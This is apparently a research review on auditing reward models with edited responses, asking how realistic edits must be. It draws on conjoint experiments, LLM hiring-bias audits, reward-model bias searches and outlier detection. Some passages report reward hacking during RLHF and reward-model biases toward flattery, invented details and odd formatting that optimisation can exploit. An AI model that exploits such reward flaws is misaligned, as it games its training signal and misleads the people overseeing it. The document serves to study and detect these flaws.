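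In an invented example, being a woman adds 6 points of support for candidates who would cut military spending and subtracts 4 points for candidates who would not. Weighting the two groups equally gives an average effect of +1 point. With the same voters, the average effect is 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = +5 points in a party where 90% of candidates favour cuts, and −3 points in a party where 10% do. The equal-weight figure is off by the difference between the two group effects multiplied by the error in the group shares. For the first party, that is 10 × 0.4 = 4 points. The error in RATE when additivity fails has the same form, and both errors are zero if the attribute has the same effect everywhere.

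De la Cuesta and colleagues applied this to a 2019 experiment by Ono and Burden, in which 1,583 respondents each judged ten pairs of candidates described by 13 attributes. Being a woman seemed to lower support for presidential candidates by 2.42 percentage points and for congressional candidates by only 0.09. But two-thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, whereas among 296 actual Republican legislators, one was pro-choice and two were neutral. With profiles weighted to match the 115th Congress, being a woman lowered support for Republican congressional candidates by 1.98 points and raised it for Democratic ones by 5.69. The presidential result barely changed, because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes in presidential races.

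These congressional figures deserve some caution because they come from a simulation. De la Cuesta and colleagues fitted a model to the original answers, treated it as the truth and ran realistic profiles through it. When they estimated the effects directly from the original answers, the congressional pattern had the same signs but much wider margins of error, and with both offices pooled, the 95% intervals for both parties included zero. The reversal is therefore only plausible, although it follows from arithmetic that the answer depends on the weights.

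Their breakdown of the gap is perhaps more useful to an auditor. Party explained less than a fifth of the difference between the equal-weight and Democratic estimates for Congress. The rest came from many other attributes, most of which contributed little; security policy, for example, accounted for about 1.6 points. An auditor who fixes only the most obvious oddity in a set of edited responses may leave most of the error in place.

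An auditor can calculate how much data reweighting leaves. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

for weights $w_i$. If an auditor has 1,000 edited pairs, half from each of two groups, and the target mix is 95 to 5, the weights are 1.9 and 0.1 and the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 552. De la Cuesta and colleagues accordingly recommend building the target distribution into the experiment from the start.

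The target distribution need not exist yet. A second reanalysis measured how much a candidate gains from belonging to the respondent's own party. The advantage was 61.8 points when each other attribute appeared only 20% of the time and 38.4 when each appeared 80% of the time. Neither setting matches real conditions, but they show how much party would matter to poorly and well informed voters. Similarly, an auditor working before training begins can target the responses of an optimised policy that does not exist yet.

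A profile has 13 listed attributes, and public records give the frequencies of most of them. The comparison with reward models fails here because no such list exists for a chatbot's reply, so an auditor cannot look up the weights. Statistical tests of the distance between two collections of text only partly solve this problem.

### Hiring audits with more of the context

Audits of language models used as recruiters follow the same method as perturbation audits of reward models. The auditor shows a model two versions of a résumé that differ only in the applicant's name and counts how often each version gets an interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) kept the résumés the same but changed the surrounding context.

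Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from information technology and signalled race and gender through names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination, and they averaged the results. In the simple setting, which followed earlier studies, four open models showed racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. They then added a company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's text, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Those gaps disappeared when the models wrote out brief reasoning before deciding, and came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's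 text made little difference.

The added context may have exposed a bias that the simple test concealed, rather than created one, because it also made the models more selective. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one, and Gemma-3 12B went from 86% to 54%. A slight preference changes a yes-or-no decision only for candidates near the cut-off, and a model that accepts nearly everyone has few of those. Rejecting nearly everyone causes the same problem. Karvonen and Marks had to substitute an older Claude model in the selective condition because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost all applicants. A scalar reward has no cut-off of this kind, but an audit that counts reversed rankings does.

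Their setting was realistic only in some respects. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that it mostly lacked the detailed job descriptions that real screening would include. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models using about 6,000 real American job postings, though the prompts gave only the firm, job title, location and date of each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points. Models released from 2024 onwards showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names, of 3.01 points at most. Karvonen and Marks found a gap in the same direction, but a much larger one. Gao, Jiang and Yan's prompts also had no culture text and no demand for selectivity, and most of their models were different, so comparing the two studies cannot show which of these differences matters.

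Extra realism does not always change the result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, JobFair, in which gender bias stayed largely the same when researchers modified the content of the résumés. This is similar to the result for presidential candidates in the conjoint study. When an attribute's effect does not depend on what surrounds it, a poorly chosen distribution does not distort the result.

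Making résumés more realistic can also make it harder to isolate the effect of gender, because real résumés signal it in several ways at once. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) varied together the name and title, the pronouns, and stereotyped descriptions such as "understanding" for women and "technical" for men. Across 2,484 résumés, five models gave the male version an average salary estimate 1% to 3% higher in both of the recruiter roles they were assigned. On 300 of the résumés, the team then gave both versions the same descriptions and varied only the name, title and pronouns. The male version still received a higher estimate from three of four models in one role and one of four in the other. Where this gap was detectable, it was roughly a third to three-fifths of the original. Varying all the signals together may be closer to what a recruiter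 reads, but the measured effect then includes the effect of the descriptions as well as that of gender.

### Rare, impossible and oddly combined

Conjoint researchers often delete impossible profiles, such as a doctor without a college degree. De la Cuesta and colleagues warn that this is not enough, because a possible profile can still be rare. Congress has many Republicans and many pro-choice members, but few who are both. One such legislator existed, so a researcher who deletes only impossible profiles would keep the pro-choice Republican. An auditor who checks the frequency of each attribute separately will also miss that the combination is rare.

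Some requests to an editor are strictly impossible to fulfil, such as writing a one-word reply that contains a numbered list of steps. The line between possible and impossible responses is less sharp for a policy, because a language model gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, unless the developer's settings discard the least likely ones during sampling. Whether an unlikely kind of response appears in practice therefore depends on the number of samples. A kind of response with probability $p$ appears at least once in $M$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^M$. In a million samples, a kind with a probability of one in 100,000 will almost certainly appear, while one with a probability of one in a billion has about a 0.1% chance of appearing.

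The difference between rare replies and replies that never occur grows when a reward model is used to select replies. If 1% of a policy's replies are of some kind, 15% of batches of 16 will contain at least one. If the reward model always ranks that kind first, best-of-16 sampling alone will raise its share from 1% to 15%. Selection cannot increase the share of replies the policy never produces. An auditor therefore has much better reason to ignore edits that the reference policy will never produce than edits it produces rarely, especially if the rare ones score well.

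### Four hard cases

Wang and colleagues found that a leading reward model from Skywork often gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. Their search, which repeatedly varies promising attributes, began with one sampled response that had a typo. It moved from spelling errors, which lowered the score by 0.40 on average, to doubled words, then extra spacing, and finally triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41. Hardly any chatbot writes this way, though badly converted documents might put such text in a preference dataset. Optimisation is also unlikely to produce it. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a gain of 0.41 multiplies the odds by 60, so a triple-spaced reply that starts out a billion times less likely than its normally spaced version is still about 17 million times less likely afterwards. A smaller $\beta$ narrows the gap in theory, but training would still almost never sample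 such a reply. The finding is therefore only weak evidence of a risk in training, although it is good evidence of a flaw in the reward model.

The reply "What a brilliant question! Ethanol boils at 78 °C." joins flattery to a dry factual answer. Both are common, but a terse policy seldom combines them, while a chatbot that already flatters its users may do so daily. Whether the reply is realistic therefore depends more on the policy than on the text. This can also change during training, as in the example where flattering openings went from one reply in a thousand to one in 19. Fein and colleagues found that sycophancy biases persist even in high-quality reward models, so an auditor could be wrong to dismiss this edit early because the reference policy rarely produces it.

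Fluent, confident, false answers pose the opposite problem because they look normal. Wang and colleagues asked about plausible events that never happened and had language models add invented details to the answers. The details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although a Claude model acting as judge preferred the embellished version only about 16% of the time. Chatbots do write such answers, so a filter that removes improbable text should keep them, and probably would. The prompts may be less realistic than the answers, because they were synthetic. How much the bias matters in practice depends on how often people ask about things that never happened.

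Finally, suppose an auditor translates an English reply into Swahili. A policy would almost never give that reply to the original English prompt. If the auditor translates the prompt too, a reply in Swahili is expected, though the translation may keep English idioms and examples that a policy writing directly in Swahili would avoid. If the preference data was all in English, the translated pair lies far outside $q$ however natural it reads, but such exchanges are routine for a chatbot with many users in Tanzania. An auditor who defined realism by the preference data would exclude these pairs and learn nothing about the scores that shape the replies those users get.

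## How far edited responses lie from ordinary ones

The first premise of the case against perturbation audits is that policies would seldom or never write the edited responses. Wang and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence. For each of 17 suspected biases of a reward model, they counted how often the attribute appeared in unedited responses. The rates ranged from zero to a third.

### A search for biases

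They audited Skywork-V2-8B, a scalar reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They call an attribute a bias if adding it raises the average reward while a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the attribute less than half the time. The search for such attributes ran separately on each of 20 topics:

1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the topic's prompts, and Skywork-V2-8B scored the answers.
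2. A language model read several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposed attributes that were more common among the high-scoring ones. Merging similar proposals left 64 candidates.
3. GPT-5 mini rewrote answers to add each attribute, and the reward model and the judge compared the versions.
4. The search kept the candidates that best combined a high reward with a low opinion from the judge. A language model then wrote four variations on each, and the testing started again, for five rounds in all.

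The team tested the surviving attributes again on new prompts, using three editors from different companies (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast). It then manually removed duplicates and attributes that people would not find undesirable, which left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, the reward model's preference and the judge's dislike were both statistically significant for 10 of the 17, under a test that required evidence from at least two of the three editors.

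The preference for lists appeared in an earlier check of the method, which tested seven formatting features on 64 synthetic how-to prompts. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture, the reward model favoured only bold text. Chatbots often write lists, so an edited response with a list is not unusual.

### How often the attributes occur unedited

The same is not true of many of the attributes that the search found. GPT-5 mini checked whether each response had the attribute before and after rewriting. The table shows eight of the 17 attributes.

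| Attribute | Topic of the prompts | Unedited responses | Rewritten responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| Ending with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Checklist for reporting the behaviour | Unethical behaviour | 0.0% | 91.8% |
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.6% | 98.4% |
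| Common mistakes that lead to discovery | Unethical behaviour | 5.5% | 94.9% |
| Cognitive psychology vocabulary | The model's consciousness | 13.3% | 96.4% |
| Long bullets or paragraphs | TikTok ideas | 29.7% | 77.3% |
| Praising vigilance as responsible scepticism | Conspiracy theories | 33.1% | 99.9% |

Across all 17 attributes, the median rate of occurrence in unedited responses was 5.5%. Five attributes never occurred, three more occurred in 2% or less of responses, and six occurred in more than 10%. The first premise therefore holds for triple spaces but not for praise for vigilance, at least for these policies. The policies were fairly small open models answering synthetic prompts, and the rates would differ for others. For example, a model trained on forum answers might well end its replies with "Hope this helps!".

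The search procedure helps explain why so many attributes were rare. The first proposals come from reading sampled responses, so they describe things that at least one policy wrote. In a separate test with planted biases, Wang and colleagues found that this step worked best when the samples included a fair share both with and without the attribute. Later variations don't have to match anything in the samples, which is how a single typo could lead to triple spaces. In a comparison of search settings that the team ran only once, more rounds of variation found more and stronger biases than proposing the same number of candidates at the start. The extra rounds also gave the search more freedom to move away from ordinary text.

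Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may never learn some of these biases, because the text that shows them may be very far from what the reference policy produces. They still think it is worth knowing about a wide range of reward-model behaviour, since it is hard to predict what will come up during optimisation. They also considered applying the naive estimator to each prompt instead of editing responses, but rejected this because responses with the attribute might be too rare to sample.

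However, the audit understates the effects of the most realistic attributes by the largest margins. The method calls for both versions in a pair to be rewrites, one with the attribute and one without. To save money, the team used the original response as the version without it, assuming that the attribute was rare in the originals. But praise of vigilance appeared in 33.1% of the originals, compared with 99.9% of the rewrites. If its effect is the same everywhere, the average score difference captures only 66.8% of that effect. For long bullets the figure is 47.6%.

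### Checks on the edits

Wang and colleagues checked the quality of their edits more carefully than most auditors do. The labels in the table measure fidelity, or whether the edit added the attribute. For minimality, they had GPT-5 mini rate pairs from 1 to 10 on how well the edit left everything else unchanged, and the vast majority scored 9 or 10. They also asked a language model that did not know the attribute to guess what differed within each pair, and it nearly always guessed correctly. They checked that the three editors produced similar score changes on the same responses.

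All of these checks compare the edited response with its original or with the instruction, but not with what a policy writes. A reply changed only by adding triple spaces would meet the rubric's description of a perfect 10. *RewardExplainer* (September 2026) similarly has GPT-4o make minimal rewrites that add a bias, then uses a second GPT-4o call to validate each one. The second call can establish whether an edit followed its instructions, but GPT-4o has no data on how often another policy produces such text.

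Requiring minimal edits can make the edited replies less realistic. One published example starts with a refusal to explain how to sneak into a concert. The editor had to add common mistakes that lead to discovery and change nothing else, so it kept the refusal and added a sentence about how nervous behaviour gets people caught. Another reply starts with a statement that the model has no information about a newspaper's corrections, then quotes the newspaper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", as saying "That's false." A policy generating a reply that discussed corrections or ways of getting caught would have written a different first sentence. Making these replies plausible would require changing the refusals, and then each edited reply would differ from its original in two respects.

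### Single tokens

The most extreme probes are the one-token replies that Christian and colleagues tested. They had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies hold about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. These include fragments of words and computer code, emoji, different kinds of white space, and control tokens that users never see.

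The prompt makes a one-word answer reasonable, so a few of these replies are realistic. One small reward model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.4. Its average token scored −6.8, and ".assertFalse", which is programming syntax, scored lowest, at −11.4. An average over the vocabulary is mostly an average over replies that no chatbot would give. When the team ranked tokens by how likely fine-tuned language models were to produce them as the next word, common words such as "The" and "A" dominated. The team adds that a different wording of the prompt might have brought this ranking closer to the reward model's.

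Christian and colleagues also searched for short sequences of tokens with very high or very low scores. Many of these sequences were ungrammatical, which the team regards as a likely difference between the reward model and a language model trained on it. Some of the results may still apply to ordinary text. References to minority groups scored poorly among single tokens, and one appeared among the lowest-scoring sequences for both the "greatest" and the "worst" thing ever. Low scores on both questions suggest that the reward model penalizes the word itself, which could also affect a normal reply that mentions the group, but an auditor would have to test that on normal replies. The team describes as uncertain the ecological validity of its findings, meaning how well they apply outside the experiment.

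### Counting attributes and combinations

The simplest way to measure realism is to sample responses from the policy on the target prompts, label each one for the attribute and calculate the share that have it. Estimating a small share requires a large sample. If none of 500 responses has the attribute, the upper 95% limit on its true frequency is about 3/500, or 0.6%. At that frequency, 9% of batches of 16 would still contain at least one such response. Labelling errors also limit precision. If the labelling model wrongly reports the attribute in 2% of responses, the auditor can't distinguish an attribute that occurs 1% of the time from one that never occurs.

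The auditor also needs to count how often features occur together. For the prompts about unethical behaviour, 5.5% of unedited responses described mistakes that lead to discovery. If 60% of responses were refusals, multiplying the two rates would give 3.3% for refusals that describe such mistakes. But the real figure could be close to zero, because the responses that describe the mistakes are probably the ones that comply with the request. An auditor can count a combination directly, but only if someone has thought to list it.

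### Likelihood under the policy

A language model can assign a probability to any text, which avoids the need for a list. Fein and colleagues use the logarithm of this probability per byte of text:

$$s_m(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $P_m$ is the probability that model $m$ assigns to each of the $T$ tokens, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Dividing by length lets the auditor compare long and short responses, and measuring length in bytes instead of tokens lets the auditor compare models that tokenize text differently. To test realism, the auditor should use the policy as $m$ and compare the edited response's value with the spread of values for the policy's own responses to the same prompt.

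Averaging log-likelihood over the whole response can hide a short, strange edit. Suppose an ordinary reply of 1,200 bytes averages −0.25 nats per byte, for a total of −300. An editor adds a 40-byte sentence that averages −1.5 per byte, for a total of −60. The new average is −360/1,240, or −0.29, which may well be within the normal range. But an ordinary 40-byte sentence would have added only −10, a difference of 50 nats, so the added sentence is more than $10^{21}$ times less likely than an ordinary one. Auditors should compute the likelihood of the edited passage separately. They should do the same for the text that follows it, since a flattering opening can make a dry second sentence surprising.

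Likelihood has other weaknesses as a measure of realism. A policy can express the same flattery in thousands of ways, so a low probability for one wording doesn't show that flattery is rare. A response that repeats one sentence many times is easy for a language model to predict, but good chatbots seldom write one, so the auditor should look for unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. Calculating likelihood also requires the policy's token probabilities, which companies often do not release.

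### A classifier for edited text

Another option is to train a classifier to distinguish edited responses from ordinary ones and test it on responses to new prompts. Suppose it labels 62% of 200 held-out texts correctly, and half of the texts are edited. Guessing would get 50%, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035.$$

The result is about 3.4 standard errors above chance (0.12/0.035). That is strong evidence of a difference if the 200 texts are independent. If they are 100 originals and their rewrites, the auditor should calculate the standard error by pair instead.

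The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on how much the two distributions differ. With balanced classes, the best possible classifier is correct with probability $(1+\text{TV})/2$, where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the two distributions in the share of texts that fall in any one set. An accuracy of 62% implies a TV of at least 0.24, so the shares differ by at least 24 percentage points for some set of texts. Allowing for sampling error, the accuracy could be as low as 55%, which lowers the bound to about 0.11. Chance-level accuracy would not show that the distributions are the same, because a stronger classifier might tell them apart.

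The classifier's output for a single text is informative too. If it is well calibrated and the classes are balanced, a predicted probability $p$ that the text is edited corresponds to a density ratio

$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ordinary}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a response has a 0.95 probability of being edited, it is 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as common among edited responses as among ordinary ones. An auditor reweighting the edited responses to match the policy would give it a weight of 1/19.

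Text with a ratio of 19 can still be common, however. An attribute that appears in 95% of edited responses and 5% of ordinary ones produces this ratio, and a busy chatbot would produce many such responses every day. The classifier may have learned to detect only the attribute that the editor deliberately added. To find out whether the edits are unrealistic in other ways, the auditor should compare edited responses that have the attribute with ordinary responses that also have it. This is possible for praise for vigilance, which appears in many ordinary responses, but not for triple spaces, which appear in none.

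Research on detecting AI-edited writing suggests that classifiers can work well at telling edited text from unedited text. *MixDetect* (2026) scores each word for AI editing, then measures the share of the text that was edited, the intensity of the editing and the product of the two. It sorts texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated with an average F1 score of 0.916 out of 1 (F1 balances missed cases against false alarms). The auditor's task is probably harder, because one chatbot has usually written the original reply and another has edited it.

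Detectors that classify a whole text at once may miss small edits. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited AI-written abstracts, and Pangram, a commercial detector, classified the results. Pangram no longer classified the edited abstract as AI-generated in 23% of cases when the researchers knew an AI had written it and in 18% when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The number of characters changed strongly predicted the classification. An auditor's minimal edit changes few characters by design, so a general-purpose detector could fail to flag a reply containing one absurd sentence.

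### Comparing whole collections

Distributional metrics compare two collections of text without judging any single response. A common one, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), converts every text to a vector and measures whether texts are more similar within their own collection than across the two:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(g,g')] + \mathbb{E}[k(h,h')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(g,h)]$$

Here $g$ and $g'$ are vectors from one collection, $h$ and $h'$ are vectors from the other, and $k$ is a similarity score. The result is zero if the distributions of vectors match.

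The measured distance depends on what the vectors record. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) damaged 500 human-written passages in nine ways, such as adding contradictions or shuffling words, and compared each damaged set with a reference collection of 3,600 passages. They also had a language model paraphrase the same 500 passages without changing the meaning. Their own metric, CHORD, applies MMD to the internal states of a large language model prompted to consider the text's coherence. The table shows how many standard deviations each result lay above the distance normally found between two sets of undamaged human text.

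| Metric | Contradictions | Shuffled words | Repeated sentences | Harmless paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (unpredictability to GPT-2) | 1.1 | 46.9 | 62.4 | 1.4 |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 vectors | 27.6 | 1.1 | 56.5 | 27.3 |
| MMD with sentence vectors | 0.0 | 0.4 | 18.9 | −0.3 |
| CHORD | 84.3 | 740 | 857 | 6.0 |

An auditor relying on perplexity would have accepted the contradictory texts, and one relying on MAUVE would have accepted the shuffled texts and flagged harmless paraphrases. CHORD detected all nine kinds of damage, but it is designed to detect incoherence, so it might miss a fluent, consistent reply in a style that the policy never uses.

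The test's design is at least as useful to auditors as the metric. Auditors can replace the human reference collection with responses from the policy, and measure the distance between two random halves of those responses to see how much variation to expect. They can also ask the editor to paraphrase responses without adding the attribute. If the paraphrases are as far from ordinary responses as the edited ones are, most of the distance comes from the editor's style. If they are much closer, the extra distance comes from the attribute or its combination with the rest of the response.

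### Detectors built on the reward model

The reward model might itself reveal when a response is unfamiliar. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested an early version of this idea using only the two reward scores in a comparison:

$$S = -\log\left(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}\right)$$

The energy score $S$ is meant to be higher for less familiar text. Translating English summaries into French, Spanish and German lowered the reward model's accuracy at picking the better summary from 72.3% to 65.7%. When a translated pair was compared with an English pair, the translated pair had the higher energy score 72.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

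This detector has a serious problem for audits because $S$ is roughly the negative of the higher reward. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give −2.2, while −2.0 and −3.5 give 1.8. A poor but ordinary reply therefore looks unfamiliar, and a bizarre reply that the reward model overrates looks familiar, even though auditors most need to catch the overrated reply. $S$ also depends on the absolute level of the scores, which has no meaning on its own. If a reward model scored every response to one prompt a few points lower, $S$ would rise for all of them, but their ranking would stay the same.

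A later method uses the reward model's internal representations instead of its scores. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM to compress each response into a short vector $s$ that keeps what is relevant to preferences and discards the rest. They then measure how far a response lies from those of the reference policy:

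$$D^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)$$

The team computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ from the reference policy's responses. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where those responses vary little. If the vectors are approximately normally distributed, $D^2$ has a known distribution. The team uses it to flag any response whose $D^2$ would be exceeded by fewer than 1% of ordinary responses.

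During reinforcement learning against a standard reward model, the share of responses flagged as outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. GPT-4 identified some responses as reward hacking because they were repetitive, off-target or excessively cautious, and these were consistently among the outliers. An auditor could apply the same test to edited responses, although Miao and colleagues did not. However, the test relied on InfoRM's compressed vectors. In a standard reward model's representations, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so the test may not work on an existing model such as Skywork-V2-8B.

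These training runs also bear on the first premise, because responses far from what the reference policy usually wrote became common once optimisation was under way. Distance from the reference policy is therefore a better guide to which inputs are realistic in best-of-N sampling and at the start of training than at the end of training.

### Whether the difference affects the score

Detecting an edit does not prove that the audit is wrong. A classifier might identify an editor by its fondness for semicolons, and the reward model might be indifferent to semicolons. For a scalar reward model, it is possible to state this precisely. Its score is typically $r = w\cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the final internal state, a long list of numbers, and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. The average score of edited responses differs from that of ordinary ones by

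$$w\cdot(\bar h_{\text{edited}} - \bar h_{\text{ordinary}}),$$

so even a large difference in the internal states has no effect on the average score if it is at right angles to $w$.

There is some evidence that a response's style is related to its score. Fein and colleagues scored 4,800 responses from 24 language models to real user prompts. For each of ten other language models, they calculated how much more likely each response was under that model than under the rest of the group. This comparison removes most of the effect of a response being generally predictable. The correlation between this relative likelihood and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, or roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16%. Every reward model they tested, including Skywork-V2-8B, showed the pattern. Because the responses were not edited,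 the study shows that a recognisable style can go with higher or lower scores, but it doesn't measure how much an editor's style changes them.

Studies of chatbots acting as judges give similar but less clear evidence. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examines how much more judges support text from their own model family. Controlling for how likely each text was under the judge reduced the coefficient for family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The paper cautions that this is not a causal estimate, because better writing may also be easier to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that predictability did not fully explain the bias. Even among the quarter of texts that a judge found most predictable, judges favoured their own outputs by a ratio of 1.48 on a coding benchmark and 1.03 on a health benchmark, where 1 means no favouritism. In tests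 of single tokens, Christian and colleagues found that most reward models gave higher scores to more frequent words, regardless of the question asked, but the pattern was less consistent after they controlled for how positive the words were.

An auditor can measure the effect of style with a placebo edit, which rewrites a response without changing the attribute. Suppose placebo edits raise the score by 0.3 on average and edits that add flattery raise it by 0.5. If the effects of style and flattery add up, flattery accounts for 0.2. This check matters most when only one version in the pair is a rewrite, as in the audit of Skywork-V2-8B. If style changes how much the attribute affects the score, neither a placebo edit nor rewriting twice corrects for it.

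The auditor can check for that problem by grouping edited pairs according to how ordinary the classifier rates them, then estimating the attribute's effect in each group. If flattery adds about 0.5 in every group, the unusual style probably does not matter. If it adds 0.1 among pairs that could pass for ordinary responses and 0.9 among the obvious edits, 0.1 is a better estimate of the effect in use than the overall average. The groups should contain similar prompts, because differences in topic might otherwise explain differences in the effect. This check would not work for an attribute such as triple spaces, because every edited response would fall in the most obvious group.

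## Why scores on unusual inputs can mislead

The second premise of the case against perturbation audits is that a reward model may score improbable inputs by a different rule than probable ones. If it used the same rule for both, it would matter little that an edited response was unusual. A small example shows how this difference can arise.

Suppose a policy writes only long responses with a bullet list and short responses without one. Let $L=1$ for a long response and $B=1$ for one with a list, and consider three reward models that compute $2L$, $2B$ and $2LB$ respectively.

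| Response | $L$ | $B$ | Score under $2L$ | Score under $2B$ | Score under $2LB$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no list (ordinary) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long, with list (ordinary) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Long, no list (edited) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, with list (edited) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The three models give the same score to every ordinary response, so they would select the same responses in best-of-N sampling and have the same accuracy on preference pairs from this policy. The naive gap in average scores is 2 for length and 2 for lists under all three models.

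The three functions differ when an edit removes one attribute but keeps the other. If the auditor removes the list from a long response, the score stays at 2 under $2L$ and falls to 0 under the other two. If the auditor shortens the response but keeps the list, the score stays at 2 only under $2B$. The auditor can tell from these two edits which of the three functions the reward model computes, but could not tell from any number of ordinary responses.

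The auditor has not learned that the choice of function matters in use. As long as the policy never writes long answers without lists, the 2 points one model would give them have no effect. They would matter if the policy began writing such answers, for instance because users asked for plain prose or because optimisation made them more likely.

More generally, any reward of the form

$$r = aL + bB + c\,LB \quad\text{with}\quad a+b+c=2$$

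fits the ordinary responses perfectly. Lengthening a short answer that has no list changes the score by $a$, and $a$ could be 2, 0 or −5. Ordinary responses do not even settle whether the effect is positive or negative, so something else about the model or its training has to.

Attributes are rarely this perfectly correlated. But suppose that 1% of preference pairs include a response that is long but has no list, or short but has one. A reward model that got every one of those pairs wrong would lose only one percentage point of accuracy, which is easy to miss. In an audit that edits one attribute at a time, every pair would include such a response.

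### Predictions where there is little data

Statisticians ran into this problem when measuring which features a predictive model relies on. A popular method, permutation importance, shuffles the values of one feature across the dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) object that shuffling one of two related features creates combinations absent from the training data. For example, if a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces records of pregnant men, and the measured importance then depends partly on the model's predictions for those records.

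Hooker and Mentch tested this on simulated data for which they knew the right answer:

$$y = x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0\,x_6+0.5\,x_7+0.8\,x_8+1.2\,x_9+1.5\,x_{10}+\text{noise}$$

Each feature ranged from 0 to 1, so its coefficient gave its true importance. When all the features were independent, random forests, small neural networks and linear models all ranked them correctly. The team then made $x_1$ and $x_2$ strongly correlated (0.9) and changed nothing else. The forests and neural networks ranked these two above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, which have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. More data reduced the error, but with strong correlation it persisted even at 5,000 observations.

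A simpler case shows where the error comes from. In it, $y$ equals $x_1$ plus noise, so $x_2$ has no influence, but the two features are highly correlated. Nearly all the data then lie along a diagonal, with both features low or both high. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the space into boxes and predicts the average outcome inside each box. There are almost no data where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low. In some trees, the box containing a point in this region extends towards the points where both features are high, and the prediction is about right. In others, it extends towards the points where both are low, and the prediction is far too small. The forest's predictions in this region therefore depend on $x_2$, and shuffling $x_2$ moves many points into it.

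The 100 neural networks that Hooker and Mentch trained went wrong in a different way. Their predictions varied much more from one network to the next away from the data than near it. An auditor who probed one such network in a region without data would partly be measuring chance effects of that training run.

The linear models kept the correct ranking throughout, but they had an advantage because the true relationship was also linear. An auditor can't assume that a scalar reward model has the same advantage, because its score is linear in its final internal state but not in length or list formatting.

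The problem also occurs in real data. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important under ordinary permutation, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it, trained a new model and measured how much accuracy had fallen. The second method measures something slightly different, because a new model can make up for the missing temperature with related features such as the season. Avoiding extrapolation also takes extra modelling. According to the subtitle of the paper's later version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), variable importance "requires at least one more model".

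### Reward models that agree until the inputs change

Reward models show a similar pattern. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that fix random choices in training such as the starting weights. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each five times on the same preference data. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out preference pairs. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the standard deviation of their accuracy never exceeded 0.8 percentage points.

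The team then had the reward models pick the best of 16 responses from a new policy. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because several of the 16 responses could be about equally good. But reward models with a different pretraining seed also scored the chosen responses significantly lower than the model that chose them did. Disagreement grew as reinforcement learning went on.

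This supports the second premise, but it also suggests that making the text more realistic is not enough to fix audits. These responses were unedited, and they were unfamiliar only because the preference data came from a different source than the policy that wrote them, as is usual in practice. A response can be typical of the policy even when the preference data barely constrain how the reward model scores it.

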